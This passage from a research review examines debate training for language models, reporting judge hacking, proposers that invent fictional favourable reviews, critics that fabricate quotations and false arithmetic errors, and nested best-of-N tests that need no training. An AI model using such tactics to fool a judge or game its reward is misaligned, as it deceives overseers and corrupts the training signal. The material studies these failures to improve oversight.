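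The proposer filled its solution with imaginary reviews instead of examining this assumption. It wrote that a fictional critic found no flaws and a fictional judge called the logic clean, then predicted an easy win. The real judge repeated the argument step by step, including the unjustified assumption, and ruled that 128 was correct, although a critic could have exposed the mistake in two sentences.

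A trick like this works on almost any problem, which may be why judge hacking spreads so easily. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, a proposer rewarded according to known answers did much better on those than on new ones. The gap was much smaller for a proposer rewarded by the judge. Kenton and colleagues infer that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific, so even a few hackable tasks could affect a model's behaviour widely.

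To make solutions easier to check, the researchers told the proposer to write short numbered steps, hoping that the judge would evaluate each one, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in ordinary proposer-only training. In the debate runs, by contrast, the proposer did not develop the impersonation habit, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

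The standard judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own, so it did not depend heavily on the critic. To make it more dependent, Kenton and colleagues turned off its reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words. The proposer-only run then went wrong faster. A critique slowed the judge's decline, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, the proposer came close to the accuracy it had reached under the standard judge with a critique alone. Preliminary runs with the standard judge had found no benefit from a rebuttal.

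The critic facing the weakened judge relied mostly on bluffs, whether or not a rebuttal followed. It fabricated quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer responded with bold type, capital letters and accusations of its own. Yet the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics after hearing both sides. The rebuttal apparently helped by giving the judge a reason to doubt the critic, without making either player more honest.

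### Players told to be wrong

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the reward could overcome bad instructions. They told the proposer to solve each problem privately, then write a solution with a subtle mistake that led to a wrong answer. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily, as when it wrote where the judge could see it that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Later in training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and its accuracy recovered to about the same peak as with the normal prompt.

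The proposer also recovered without a critic, so the recovery did not depend on debate. Ignoring the instruction was apparently an easier way to win than following it. As before, debate helped by keeping the judge reliable for longer. The researchers call this a mild test because a model whose misaligned behaviour came from earlier training might give it up less readily than one that is only following a prompt.

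In another run with the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to mislead by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. Training discouraged the critic from defending wrong solutions, because doing so lowered its reward, but nothing discouraged it from attacking correct ones. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors that the judge believed. The judge's correlation was worse, but the proposer still reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in a debate with normal prompts.

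### Why critiques needed a word limit

Kenton and colleagues got these results only after limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and the researchers' blog post reports that the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

The critic has several advantages. It sees the solution before writing, so it can adapt its attack, while the proposer has to produce a solution that will withstand any attack. In a two-turn debate, the critic also has the last word. This judge was biased towards longer text, and the critic could write as much as it liked. Kenton and colleagues now think that hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training with current models unless the rules restrict the players.

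Peak accuracy was similar at all three word limits, but at the 150-word limit the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. Even with the limits, critiques contained words in all capitals and declarations that the solution had a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

A 150-word limit suits competition mathematics, where one false step is often enough to invalidate a solution and a critic can describe it briefly. The limit would do more harm elsewhere, because explaining why a research plan confuses two causes, or why a change to one file breaks another, could easily take more words than that. A critic that can't explain a subtle flaw may do better with an obvious bluff. The limit also doesn't remove the judge's bias. It restricts one way of exploiting it, and a different judge might have a bias that can be exploited in a few words.

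### Does an unfair critic matter?

Developers discard the critic's text before deployment, so an unfair critique matters only through its effect on the proposer. Kenton and colleagues see some merit in giving the critic an advantage, because the proposer then has to write an overwhelmingly convincing solution to win. The run with the misleading critic supports this view, at least for mathematics, since the proposer's peak accuracy hardly changed. The Qwen runs also support it.

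In both cases, the lies seem to have lowered the scores of correct and incorrect solutions without reversing their order, but this isn't guaranteed. Lies may work better against some correct solutions than others, such as those that are brief or use an unusual method. Training would then teach the proposer to avoid such solutions, even when they are the best available. In mathematics, the damage is limited because a wrong answer remains wrong however well the proposer presents it. In an essay or a research plan, the proposer might learn to hedge every claim to give the critic less to attack, and there would be no answer key to reveal the change.

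An unfair critic also makes the training run harder to supervise. A developer who audits a sample of verdicts would find the judge rejecting good work and could not easily tell whether the proposer was improving anyway. Kenton and colleagues say the critic's tactics do not inspire confidence, and they list hacking in the later turns among the main problems to fix.

### Knowing the truth and persuading the judge of it

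One possible fix is to reward the critic for being right. Kenton and colleagues tested whether the model could learn this by freezing the proposer and training only the critic, using the known answers. In one version, the critic only had to classify each solution as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do so reasonably well. In the other, it earned reward only if the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack incorrect ones, and it improved only slowly.

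So the model could tell good solutions from bad ones, but its arguments didn't reliably convey the difference to the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge too resistant to changing its verdict. Under either explanation, a better critic won't help much without a more receptive judge. Radhakrishnan's judge improved when trained on debates with known answers, but nobody has shown that such training carries over to tasks with unknown answers.

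*Critique-RL* (Xi and colleagues, 2026) also uses known answers, but its critic doesn't have to persuade a judge. The critic is first rewarded for telling correct work from incorrect, then for feedback that leads another model to a better second attempt, while preserving its ability to judge correctness. The method improved Qwen2.5-7B's results by about 9% on the kinds of task it trained on and 6% on others. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) doesn't use known answers. Instead, a judge rewards a critique for identifying a real weakness and for leading to a revision that improves on it. The judge can compare the work before and after revision, but a persuasive critic might still fool it about whether the weakness was real.

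The team behind the Qwen runs suggests having both sides write their closing statements simultaneously. The critic could then no longer save its attack for a moment when the proposer can't reply, but it would still gain from attacking correct solutions. Another suggestion is a large penalty whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. That directly targets the incentive to attack correct solutions, but somebody has to decide whether the proposer has shown it. If this is the same judge that wrongly accepted the critique, the proposer gains a reason to call every critique spurious.

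### Objections that something else can check

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using an external tool instead of a judge to decide who wins. The critic names one specific thing that is likely to be wrong with the proposer's output, such as a false claim in a biography or an input on which a program will fail, and the tool checks it. If the flaw is real, the critic gets 1 and the proposer 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed, so writing in capital letters doesn't help the critic.

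The game remains adversarial, and it saves work because the tool does not have to check everything. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies, with Wikipedia as the reference. The share of correct claims rose from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 77,000 checks. An existing method that checks every claim reached 86.7% and needed 439,000. On a set of programming benchmarks, the starting model averaged 50.8. Their method raised the average to 53.2 after training on 2,000 problems, while a method that ran every available test reached 52.3 after training on about 22,000.

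Two variations show what the results depend on. When the researchers replaced the checker's findings with random labels, the smaller Qwen3-4B ended slightly less accurate than before training. When they used a static critic instead, the results were harder to interpret:

| Qwen3-4B, eight-sentence biographies | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
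| Random labels | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Static critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With the static critic, the proposer wrote about two fewer correct claims per biography, but also more than eight fewer incorrect ones. Wu and colleagues dismiss the static critic's score as superficial because the proposer wrote fewer claims, which understates the improvement. The trained critic still did better overall, since it removed nearly as many errors while adding correct claims.

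On code, the static critic became less effective as the proposer adapted. The share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's stayed above 39%. The resulting scores on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, were 93.3% with the trained critic and 92.1% with the static one, a difference of two problems. Kenton and colleagues also found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic was no better than no critic.

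*RLAC* only works when something can check the critic's objection. Checking one claim is much easier than evaluating a whole biography, so the method works on some tasks that a plain answer key can't grade. It can't determine whether an argument is misleading or a research question is worth asking. A hybrid might send checkable objections to a tool and leave the rest to the judge, but the critic would then have an incentive to raise objections that no tool can check.

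### A prover and an estimator that did not learn

The training runs so far used simple debates with at most a few turns, far from the protocols that the theory recommends. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a negative result from an attempt to train one of the recommended protocols, prover-estimator debate, in which the critic gives a probability to each of the proposer's subclaims.

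The questions again came from QuALITY, and the proposer opened by claiming that a certain answer was correct. After the critic gave its probabilities, the proposer picked a subclaim to continue with, ideally one where the critic's probability was badly wrong. This process repeated until the debate reached a claim simple enough for a much stronger model, such as GPT-5-mini, to check.

The critic trained on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability it gives a claim and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). If it gives 0.9 to a false claim, the penalty is 0.81. If it always gives 0.5, the penalty is always 0.25. The critic trained at every iteration, while the proposer trained by RL at every fifth. Most runs used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and Guan and Hou also tried 3-billion and 8-billion versions.

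Neither player clearly improved. The critic's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and the proposer's reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the critic answered close to 0.5 every time.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between incentives and optimization. A game can have an honest equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy, but training may be unable to find it. The distinction is sound, and Buhl and colleagues' safety case has a gap at the same point. But these runs are weak evidence that the protocol has this mismatch. The proposer's outputs barely changed from the original model's, so the players never reached or, as far as anyone can tell, approached a bad equilibrium. A proposer that can't write relevant subclaims gives the critic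 nothing useful to learn from, whatever the incentives are.

The paper argues that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, yet it lists small models, shallow debates and noisy labels from the checking model among its limitations. The main runs lasted up to 100 iterations, which gave the proposer about twenty updates. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations. For a better test, Guan and Hou propose starting with reliable labels and coherent subclaims, and training the critic alone until its probabilities are accurate. They would then train both players together. Once that training was stable, they would introduce the deep, obfuscated arguments that the protocol is meant to handle.

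## How can debate training be tested by sampling instead of training?

Training makes high-scoring outputs more common. Researchers can imitate part of this without changing the model's weights, by sampling many outputs and counting more heavily the ones the judge prefers. If the preferred outputs are also more often correct, the debate design is pushing the proposer toward correct outputs. The team behind the Qwen runs distinguishes three kinds of test that need no training run: measuring debates at the starting point, reweighting a large pool of samples, and optimizing the players' prompts instead of their weights.

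### Measuring debates at the starting point

The simplest test is to run debates between untrained players on problems with known answers. This measures the judge's accuracy, as in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and how closely the proposer's reward follows correctness, which matters more for training.

Researchers have to check whether correct solutions get higher scores than incorrect ones within each problem. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 to every solution of an easy problem and 0.2 to every solution of a hard one. Across the two problems, high scores go with correct solutions, because more of the easy problem's solutions are correct. But the proposer would learn nothing, because all its attempts at any one problem earn the same reward.

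The team behind the Qwen runs relied mostly on tests of this kind, revising the prompts for the debaters and the judge until the debates looked sensible and the proposer's reward tracked its accuracy. These tests need little compute, since one or two debates per solution are enough, but they show only how the players behave before training. In the team's own training run with the longer debate, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply only after about 50 steps, once the critic had learned to condemn everything. More generally, a low rate of bad behaviour at the start is little reassurance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that how often a model cheated on coding tasks before RL did not determine how soon cheating took over.

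The team also separates the choices that set a run's starting point, such as the prompts and the initial weights, from those that determine where training leads, such as the order of turns and the judge's criteria. They suspect that a long run may erase the effect of the prompts. If so, a test at the starting point can mislead a developer comparing two sets of rules, because a temporary difference caused by the prompts could hide the lasting difference caused by the rules.

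### Reweighting a pool of samples

The second kind of test estimates what would happen if high-scoring outputs became more common. Researchers sample a large pool of outputs, score them all, and shift probability towards the ones with high scores. They then calculate how often an output drawn with the new probabilities would be correct. They repeat this with gradually larger shifts to see how accuracy changes as optimization pressure grows.

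Best-of-N is one way to do this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used it alongside RL to study what happens to true quality when a model optimizes an imperfect score. Another way is to give each output a weight that grows exponentially with its score:

weight of an output = exp(β × its score) / sum of exp(β × score) over the whole pool

When β is 0, every output has the same weight. As β grows, the highest-scoring outputs get more and more of the weight. The formula comes from a common form of RL that rewards a high score but penalizes the model for drifting from its original behaviour. The ideal result of such training is the original model with its outputs reweighted in this way, so reweighting a large enough pool of outputs approximates that result without updating the model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad,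 El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) did this with 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts.

That result applies to a single player with a fixed reward. In a debate, the proposer's best choice depends on how the critic behaves, and reweighting the critic changes the proposer's scores.

Reweighting also can't reveal a behaviour missing from the pool. Suppose one solution in 10,000 contains a trick that always fools the judge. A pool of 50 solutions has about a 0.5% chance of including it. A run on the scale of the Qwen runs generates about 50,000 solutions, so it would probably produce the trick several times, and each reward would make the trick more likely to recur. RL can also reach behaviour that the original model would almost never produce, through small changes that each earn a little more reward.

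### Optimizing the prompt instead of the weights

In the third kind of test, the model's weights stay the same but its instructions or context improve between rounds. Researchers can show a debater its earlier debates and their scores, or use a program to rewrite its prompt and keep the versions that win.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) evolved written debate strategies over 20 generations and rated them by Elo, the system used to rank chess players from their results. In one family of strategies, designed for manipulation, the prompts told the debater in slightly different words to establish itself as the leading authority on the topic. These prompts grew longer and more elaborate over the generations.

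The advantage of this method is that the same prompt applies to every question. Best-of-N picks a winner separately for each question, so it may pick a different trick each time and never show that one trick works on all of them. A prompt that wins across many questions contains a general strategy that researchers can read. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that raised a judge's approval rate for a system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

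It is less clear that a model trained with RL would find the same tricks. A prompt can only change behaviour in ways the model can follow from written instructions or examples, and Wahi points out that a small change in wording can have a large effect. The team behind the Qwen runs briefly tried letting debaters learn from their context. The debaters reasoned openly about how to persuade the judge, but the team felt this was different from what RL would find and decided to concentrate on getting RL to work.

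### Nested best-of-N, step by step

Arcadia Alignment developed a test of the second kind that optimizes the proposer and the critic separately. The pool contains N solutions and M critiques. The proposer chooses from n of the solutions, and the critic chooses from m of the critiques.

1. The proposer writes N solutions to a problem.
2. The critic writes M critiques of each solution.
3. The judge scores every pair of a solution and a critique.
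4. For each solution, the researchers calculate the average judge score that would result if the critic drew m of the critiques at random and kept the one with the lowest score. This is the critic's best-of-m.
5. They rank the solutions by these averages and calculate how likely each one is to be selected if the proposer draws n solutions at random and keeps the highest-ranked. This is the proposer's best-of-n.
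6. They add up the probabilities of the correct solutions. The total is proposer accuracy.

Only the last step uses the known answers. The critic's selection comes first because the proposer should be looking for a solution that survives a strong critique. As n and m grow, the result approaches the one described in debate theory, where the proposer picks the solution least damaged by its strongest critique.

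Researchers can reuse the same pool and scores when they change n or m, so they can increase the optimization pressure on one player while holding the other fixed. Setting m to 1 applies no selection to the critic, which corresponds to a static critic. The difference in accuracy between m = 1 and m = 10 estimates how much accuracy optimizing the critic adds.

To include rebuttals, the proposer writes R of them for each critique, and the judge scores each complete debate. The researchers first calculate the average score a solution would have after each critique if the proposer kept the best of several rebuttals, then continue from step 4. Suppose a critique lowers a solution's score to 0.2, and two equally likely rebuttals would raise it to 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. If the proposer draws twice, it has a 75% chance of drawing the better rebuttal at least once, so the average score after the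 critique is 0.6. The critic then has less reason to choose that critique, which is useful if the critique was a bluff but harmful if it was right.

### The probability of selecting each solution

The researchers could carry out step 5 literally, by drawing n solutions and keeping the best one, but a single draw would be very noisy. Since all the solutions already have scores, they can calculate the exact probability of each outcome. Number the solutions by rank, so that rank 1 is the worst and rank N is the best. For n draws with replacement (meaning that the same solution can come up more than once), the probability that the solution at rank r is selected is:

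P(rank r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that no draw beats rank r, and the second is the probability that every draw is worse than rank r. Their difference is the probability that rank r is the best solution drawn. The same formula works for the critic with the ranking reversed, so the critique that leads to the lowest score counts as the best.

With one draw, each of the N solutions has a probability of 1/N, the same as sampling from the original model. With ten draws from 50 solutions, the top solution has about an 18% chance of being selected, and there is about an 89% chance that one of the top ten is selected. With very many draws, the top solution is almost certain to be selected.

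*Majority of the Bests* (2025) estimates similar probabilities by simulation, drawing many subsets from one pool with replacement and recording which answer scores highest in each. Gao and colleagues also reuse a single pool, but they average over subsets in which no sample appears twice. Their method would give the top solution of 50 a 20% probability of being selected, compared with 18% when drawing with replacement. The difference is small when the pool is much larger than the number of draws.

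### A worked example

Suppose the proposer writes four solutions, A to D, and draws four times, so N and n are both 4. The formula gives the best-ranked solution a probability of 175/256, or 68.4%. The next three have probabilities of 25.4%, 5.9% and 0.4%.

The critic writes two critiques of each solution. The last two columns of the table show each solution's average score without selection and its average score when the critic draws twice from those critiques and keeps the harsher draw. The same critique can be drawn both times, so the critic has a 75% chance of finding the harsher of the two.

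| Solution | Correct? | Judge alone | First critique | Second critique | Unselected critic | Best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| C | No | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| D | Yes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The first case uses only the judge. Before selection, each solution is equally likely, so the average score is 0.625 and proposer accuracy is 50%. Selection then produces judge hacking on a small scale, because it favours A, which is wrong. The average score rises to 0.849, but accuracy falls to 26%, because the only correct solutions, B and D, have probabilities of 25.4% and 0.4%.

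A starting-point test might have missed this problem. If C were the correct solution and D the incorrect one, the correct solutions would average 0.65 and the incorrect ones 0.60, which looks mildly encouraging. But selection would still favour A, and accuracy would fall to 31%, because strong optimization depends mainly on the highest-scoring solutions rather than the average across the pool.

With the critic added, both critiques of A lower its score, the second drastically. D's score goes up, which can happen when the critic finds no convincing flaw in a solution the judge had rated as doubtful. With an unselected critic, the order becomes B, D, A, C. The two correct solutions are at the top, so accuracy is 68.4% + 25.4%, or about 94%.

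Letting the critic choose the harsher critique lowers every solution's score. The average score of the selected solution falls from 0.63 to 0.58, so the critic does better at its objective. But accuracy stays at 94% because the order is still B, D, A, C, and optimizing the critic affects this measure of accuracy only if it changes the ranking.

Suppose instead that the first critique of A is poor and leaves A's score at 0.9. With an unselected critic, A averages 0.55 and moves ahead of D, and accuracy is only 74%. A critic that draws twice will usually find the second critique, which lowers A's average to 0.375, puts A back below D and returns accuracy to 94%. Critic selection helps here because only one of the two critiques exposes the error.

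The same selection can lower accuracy when the harshest critique is a lie. Suppose the scores are those in the table, except that the second critique of B invents a flaw that the judge believes, which leaves B at 0.1. With an unselected critic, B averages 0.45 and still ranks second, and accuracy is 94%. A critic that draws twice uses the lie more often, so B's average falls to 0.275, behind A, and accuracy drops to 74%. The test can therefore show whether a stronger critic is more likely to find real errors or to invent them, provided that the pool contains both kinds of critique.

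### Averaging over critiques and choosing the harshest

A commenter on Arcadia Alignment's results pointed out that a critic can improve the ranking in two ways. First, averaging the judge's scores over many critiques makes them more reliable, even if nobody selects the harshest critique. Second, selecting the harshest critique adds adversarial pressure.

The table's scores for the unselected critic are averaged over both critiques of each solution. If each solution received only one critique at random, A would score higher than D a quarter of the time, when A drew its gentler critique (0.6) and D its harsher one (0.4). Averaging removes that mistake. This matters for comparisons with RL, because each solution got a single critique when Kenton and colleagues trained the proposer's first turn in 2026. A long run eventually averages over many critiques, but each update is much noisier than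 a score averaged over a large pool of unselected critiques.

Comparing m = 1 with m = 10 is still fair because both settings use the full pool. But a good result at m = 1 shows the value of 50 critiques per solution, more than a static critic would supply in most training runs.

### Best-of-N in the 2024 experiments

Two earlier studies had used best-of-N to make debaters more persuasive. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, a debater wrote up to 32 versions of its argument at each turn. A preference model, which like the judge had no access to the story under debate, rated each version by the probability it gave to that debater's side. The two debaters wrote at the same time, so the researchers used a dummy line in place of the opponent's argument: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."

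Almost any argument can beat that line. In one published example, the preference model gave one argument a 99.98% chance of winning and another 95%. The method picks the argument that looks best without real opposition. Solution A in the worked example, which the judge alone scored at 0.9, would do well in such a contest, but its score would fall sharply after the second critique. Nested best-of-N avoids this by scoring every solution against actual critiques before the proposer chooses.

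Kenton, Siegel and colleagues sampled four arguments and asked the debater model itself, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was the most persuasive. They chose this method because they had no access to that model's probabilities, thought it more principled to compare the arguments with each other than with a dummy argument, and expected the debater to judge persuasiveness better than the weaker models judging the debates. But the judge may have different weaknesses from the debater, and so may be persuaded by different arguments. Choosing from four arguments instead of taking the first made little difference to judge accuracy, which they considered a mildly negative sign for debate training. This is weak evidence, because training would optimize directly for the judge's verdict and their selection did not.

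In their main experiments, both studies assigned the debaters their answers and so measured judge accuracy. In Arcadia Alignment's test, selection can also change the proposer's answer, so the researchers can measure proposer accuracy.

### Why the judge has to give graded scores

The formula assumes the solutions have a clear order. If the judge could only approve or reject, A and B in the example might both be approved, and best-of-n would have no basis for choosing between them. Even eight votes per solution allow only nine possible scores, so at least six of 50 solutions would share one. Ties are worst at the top of the ranking, where strong selection puts most of the probability. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025), which trained models to do well under best-of-N on coding tasks, also found that a continuous reward was crucial.

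Ties between critiques matter less, because the solution's average score is the same whichever tied critique the critic picks. Averaging over 50 critiques also breaks most ties between solutions. Noise is the bigger problem with votes in a debate. Suppose ten critiques are equally weak, and the judge would approve the solution 75% of the time after any of them. With eight votes per critique, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 0.50 on average, just by luck. The critic will then appear to have found a strong objection, even though all ten are weak.

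Arcadia Alignment's single-word scoring avoids both problems, but the judge in a real training run would probably reason before answering. The researchers also tried a reasoning judge on one set of programming problems, sampling eight verdicts per debate, and their conclusions about optimizing the critic changed little.

A graded score can also look more precise than it is. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so if A scored 0.801 and B 0.800, A would still get 68.4% of the probability. Exponential weights depend on the size of the gap, so nearly equal scores would get nearly equal weights. With the judge-only scores in the table and β = 5, A would get 56% and B 34%, and accuracy would be 37% instead of 26%. Researchers who doubt that small score differences mean anything have a reason to try both methods.

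### Why the tree grows so fast

Every critique responds to a particular solution, and every rebuttal to a particular critique, so the players cannot reuse them elsewhere. The debates form a tree that branches at each turn. Arcadia Alignment used 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique:

50 + (50 × 50) + (50 × 50 × 20) = 50 + 2,500 + 50,000 = 52,550 debater calls per question

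The rebuttals account for 95% of the calls. The judge also has to score all 50,000 complete debates. If the critic wrote 20 closing statements in response to each rebuttal, that turn would take another million calls per question. The method is therefore least practical for the long debates that the theory relies on to break an argument into small steps.

A smaller pool of ten samples at each turn would take only 1,110 calls. But with ten draws from ten solutions, the top-ranked solution would get 65% of the probability, so the measured accuracy would depend mostly on whether that solution was correct. The pool has to be several times larger than the number of draws for the result to be stable, and studying stronger optimization requires an even larger pool.

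Another way to reduce the number of calls is to explore only the promising branches, as game-playing programs do with Monte Carlo tree search. The program would sample a few replies at each point, then concentrate on the branches the players seem likely to choose. Arcadia Alignment considered this but saw a disadvantage. The players' likely choices depend on how strongly each player is optimizing, so a tree explored for one combination of n and m could leave out branches that matter for another. The full tree takes many calls to build, but researchers can then test every combination using the same set of scores.

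## What did the sampling experiments find?

In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, published in July 2026, adding a critic usually made the selected solutions more accurate. The results for competition between the players were not encouraging. Letting the critic pick its most damaging critique, which is meant to imitate training the critic, made almost no difference on average.

### Models and questions

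In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both proposer and critic, and a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B, was the judge. Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions from three benchmarks. Ten were competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The others were grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 (an earlier version of the puzzle test that Elasky and colleagues used) and theorems from miniF2F, which the proposer had to prove in Lean. A computer can check the answers in all three domains, but the judge couldn't run the programs or proofs and had to predict from reading them whether they would pass.

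The researchers chose questions that Sonnet had solved in one to four of eight attempts, which left room for improvement. They later repeated the analysis on 30 questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet solved at least once but not every time in 50 attempts. Questions that Sonnet always or never solved would not have helped, because selecting among solutions that are all right or all wrong can't change accuracy.

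The experiments also used two other debaters (GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2) and two other judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 12B). The main patterns held across these models and on the random questions, although rebuttals helped more on the random puzzles than on the original ones.

### One judge, opposite results

The researchers first selected solutions by the judge's score alone, with no critic, as proposer-only training would. Stronger selection lowered accuracy on the programming problems but raised it on the puzzles, by about 20 percentage points between one draw and twenty.

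The judge's scores rose in both domains, so they did not reveal the difference between them. Optimizing against a judge on one kind of task would be risky if it had been found reliable only on another.

Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. High scores from the judge became harder to get, and the solutions that scored best were more often correct. In some cases accuracy began to fall again under the strongest selection, possibly because the proposer's best-scoring solutions were starting to exploit the judge despite the critic.

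Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles. On Lean proofs, it lowered accuracy while raising the proposer's scores by more than before, so the proposer won more often with worse proofs.

The rebuttal instructions may have caused this. The proposer was not allowed to concede, and if the critic said that a lemma did not exist, the proposer had to state its actual name and explain why using it was valid. When the lemma really didn't exist, the proposer could comply only by making something up, and the judge had no way to look up the lemma. In a debate about a program, the proposer can trace the code line by line on the critic's input, and the judge can check the trace.

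The gains on programs and puzzles contrast with Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals made no measurable difference. In that study, the critic could agree with the proposer, while Arcadia Alignment's critic had to attack every solution, so it raised more false objections that a rebuttal could expose. The judges also differed. Arcadia Alignment's judge answered in one word without reasoning, which may matter because Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped only after they had weakened their judge. However, letting the judge reason barely changed Arcadia Alignment's results on programs, so the difference in critics is the more likely reason those results differ from Elasky and colleagues'.

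### More debate or more thinking

A debate contains much more text than a solution, so its advantage might come from the extra computation alone. To test this, the researchers had Sonnet write new solutions after thinking privately, with a thinking budget equal to the combined length of the longest critique and rebuttal. The judge scored these solutions without a debate.

Letting the proposer think for longer made it more accurate in all three domains. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but longer thinking did better on Lean proofs. In two of the domains, selecting solutions with the judge alone still led to judge hacking, where the judge prefers wrong solutions.

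The control was one long stretch of thinking, matched to the length of a single debate. Each debate score used far more computation than that. With rebuttals, a solution's score drew on 50 critiques and 1,000 rebuttals. The experiment therefore shows that, on programs and puzzles, a single stretch of thinking that long is no substitute for scoring with many debates, but it doesn't show that debate is the best use of the same total computation.

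It also didn't test the natural combination of debate and private reasoning by the debaters themselves. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, both players thought privately and then debated. It would be useful to know, especially for Lean proofs, whether a critic still helps when both the proposer and the critic can reason privately.

### Harsher critiques, same accuracy

The main test of competition compared a critic that drew ten critiques and kept the most damaging one with a critic that drew one at random. The difference in proposer accuracy was negligible in all three domains. Selecting stronger rebuttals also added almost nothing. Arcadia Alignment concludes that prompting a critic, without training it, was sufficient on most of these questions. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary training runs, however, a frozen critic did no better than no critic.

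Only the programming problems showed a hint of an effect. Without rebuttals, selecting harsher critiques had a noisy or slightly negative effect on accuracy. With rebuttals, it appeared to improve accuracy slightly when selection on the proposer was also strong.

The researchers tested this apparent gain with a bootstrap. They redrew the questions at random with replacement, then the solutions to each question and the critiques of each solution, and recalculated the gain each time. A gain that stayed positive in nearly all of these samples would probably have been real, but this one varied too much to tell.

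A small benefit would have been hard to detect with this method. When the proposer draws only a few solutions, even a perfect critic can't help much. Suppose 30% of the proposer's solutions to a problem are correct and it draws two. Both will be wrong 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so accuracy can't exceed 51%, however well the judge ranks them.

When the critic draws only a few critiques, they are barely harsher than average and seldom change the ranking. More draws can have a larger effect, but most of the weight then falls on a handful of critiques, which makes the estimate noisier. The benefit is therefore hardest to measure with many draws, where it should be largest. With ten draws from a pool of 50, for example, a solution's score is about as noisy as a plain average of ten critiques.

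The small number of questions adds to the problem. With ten programming problems, a gain of 30 points on one raises the average by only three points, and an equal loss on another cancels it. In two of the domains, debates with rebuttals also brought accuracy close to its maximum, so a better critic could add little.

The experiments rule out a large average benefit from stronger critiques on these questions, but a modest benefit is still possible. Arcadia Alignment suggests looking for a benefit on harder questions, or under much stronger selection on the proposer. An unselected critic might no longer be enough once the proposer has learned to exploit the judge despite it.

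### When a critic can find a counterexample

The results varied widely between questions, which the average doesn't show. Selecting harsher critiques did improve accuracy on five of the ten programming problems. When the critic looked for a specific input on which a wrong program would fail, it sometimes found one and sometimes didn't. Selection favoured the critiques that succeeded, because a worked counterexample was the easiest way to convince the judge.

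One of the five is the random-walk problem described earlier, on a tree with N arms of length M. The official solution, *D*, by evima, gives the correct formula:

average steps = M² × (2 × (N/N + N/(N − 1) + … + N/1) − 1)

The proposer's guess was N × M × (N × M + N − 1).

The guess is wrong, but the error is easy to miss. For a tree with one arm, both formulas reduce to M², so a critic that tries only one-arm trees will find no error. For two arms, the correct formula gives 5M² and the guess gives 4M² + 2M. These agree only when M is 2, as in the sample printed with the problem. The smallest tree that exposes the mistake has two arms of length one.

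Both critiques described earlier miscalculated the answer for this tree. Only one gave a number different from the guess, and that critique convinced the judge.

The unsuccessful critique also included a valid counterexample, a tree with three arms of length two. The guess gives 48 for this tree and the true answer is 40, but the critique said only that the true answer was almost certainly different from 48, without calculating it. The judge gave no credit for this unfinished counterexample and full credit for a finished one with an arithmetic mistake. Selection helped here because the program was wrong. A critic that made the same confident mistake about a correct program might have been just as persuasive.

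On another programming problem, selecting harsher critiques lowered accuracy. The program had to find the cheapest mix of two types of machine with enough combined capacity. The proposer's program assumed that the total cost would fall to a single lowest point and then rise as the number of machines of one type increased. That isn't always true when machines come only in whole numbers.

The strongest critique correctly identified this assumption as a weakness. But the program gave the right answer in every example worked through in the critique, and the critique ended with the claim that the program could fail on some larger case.

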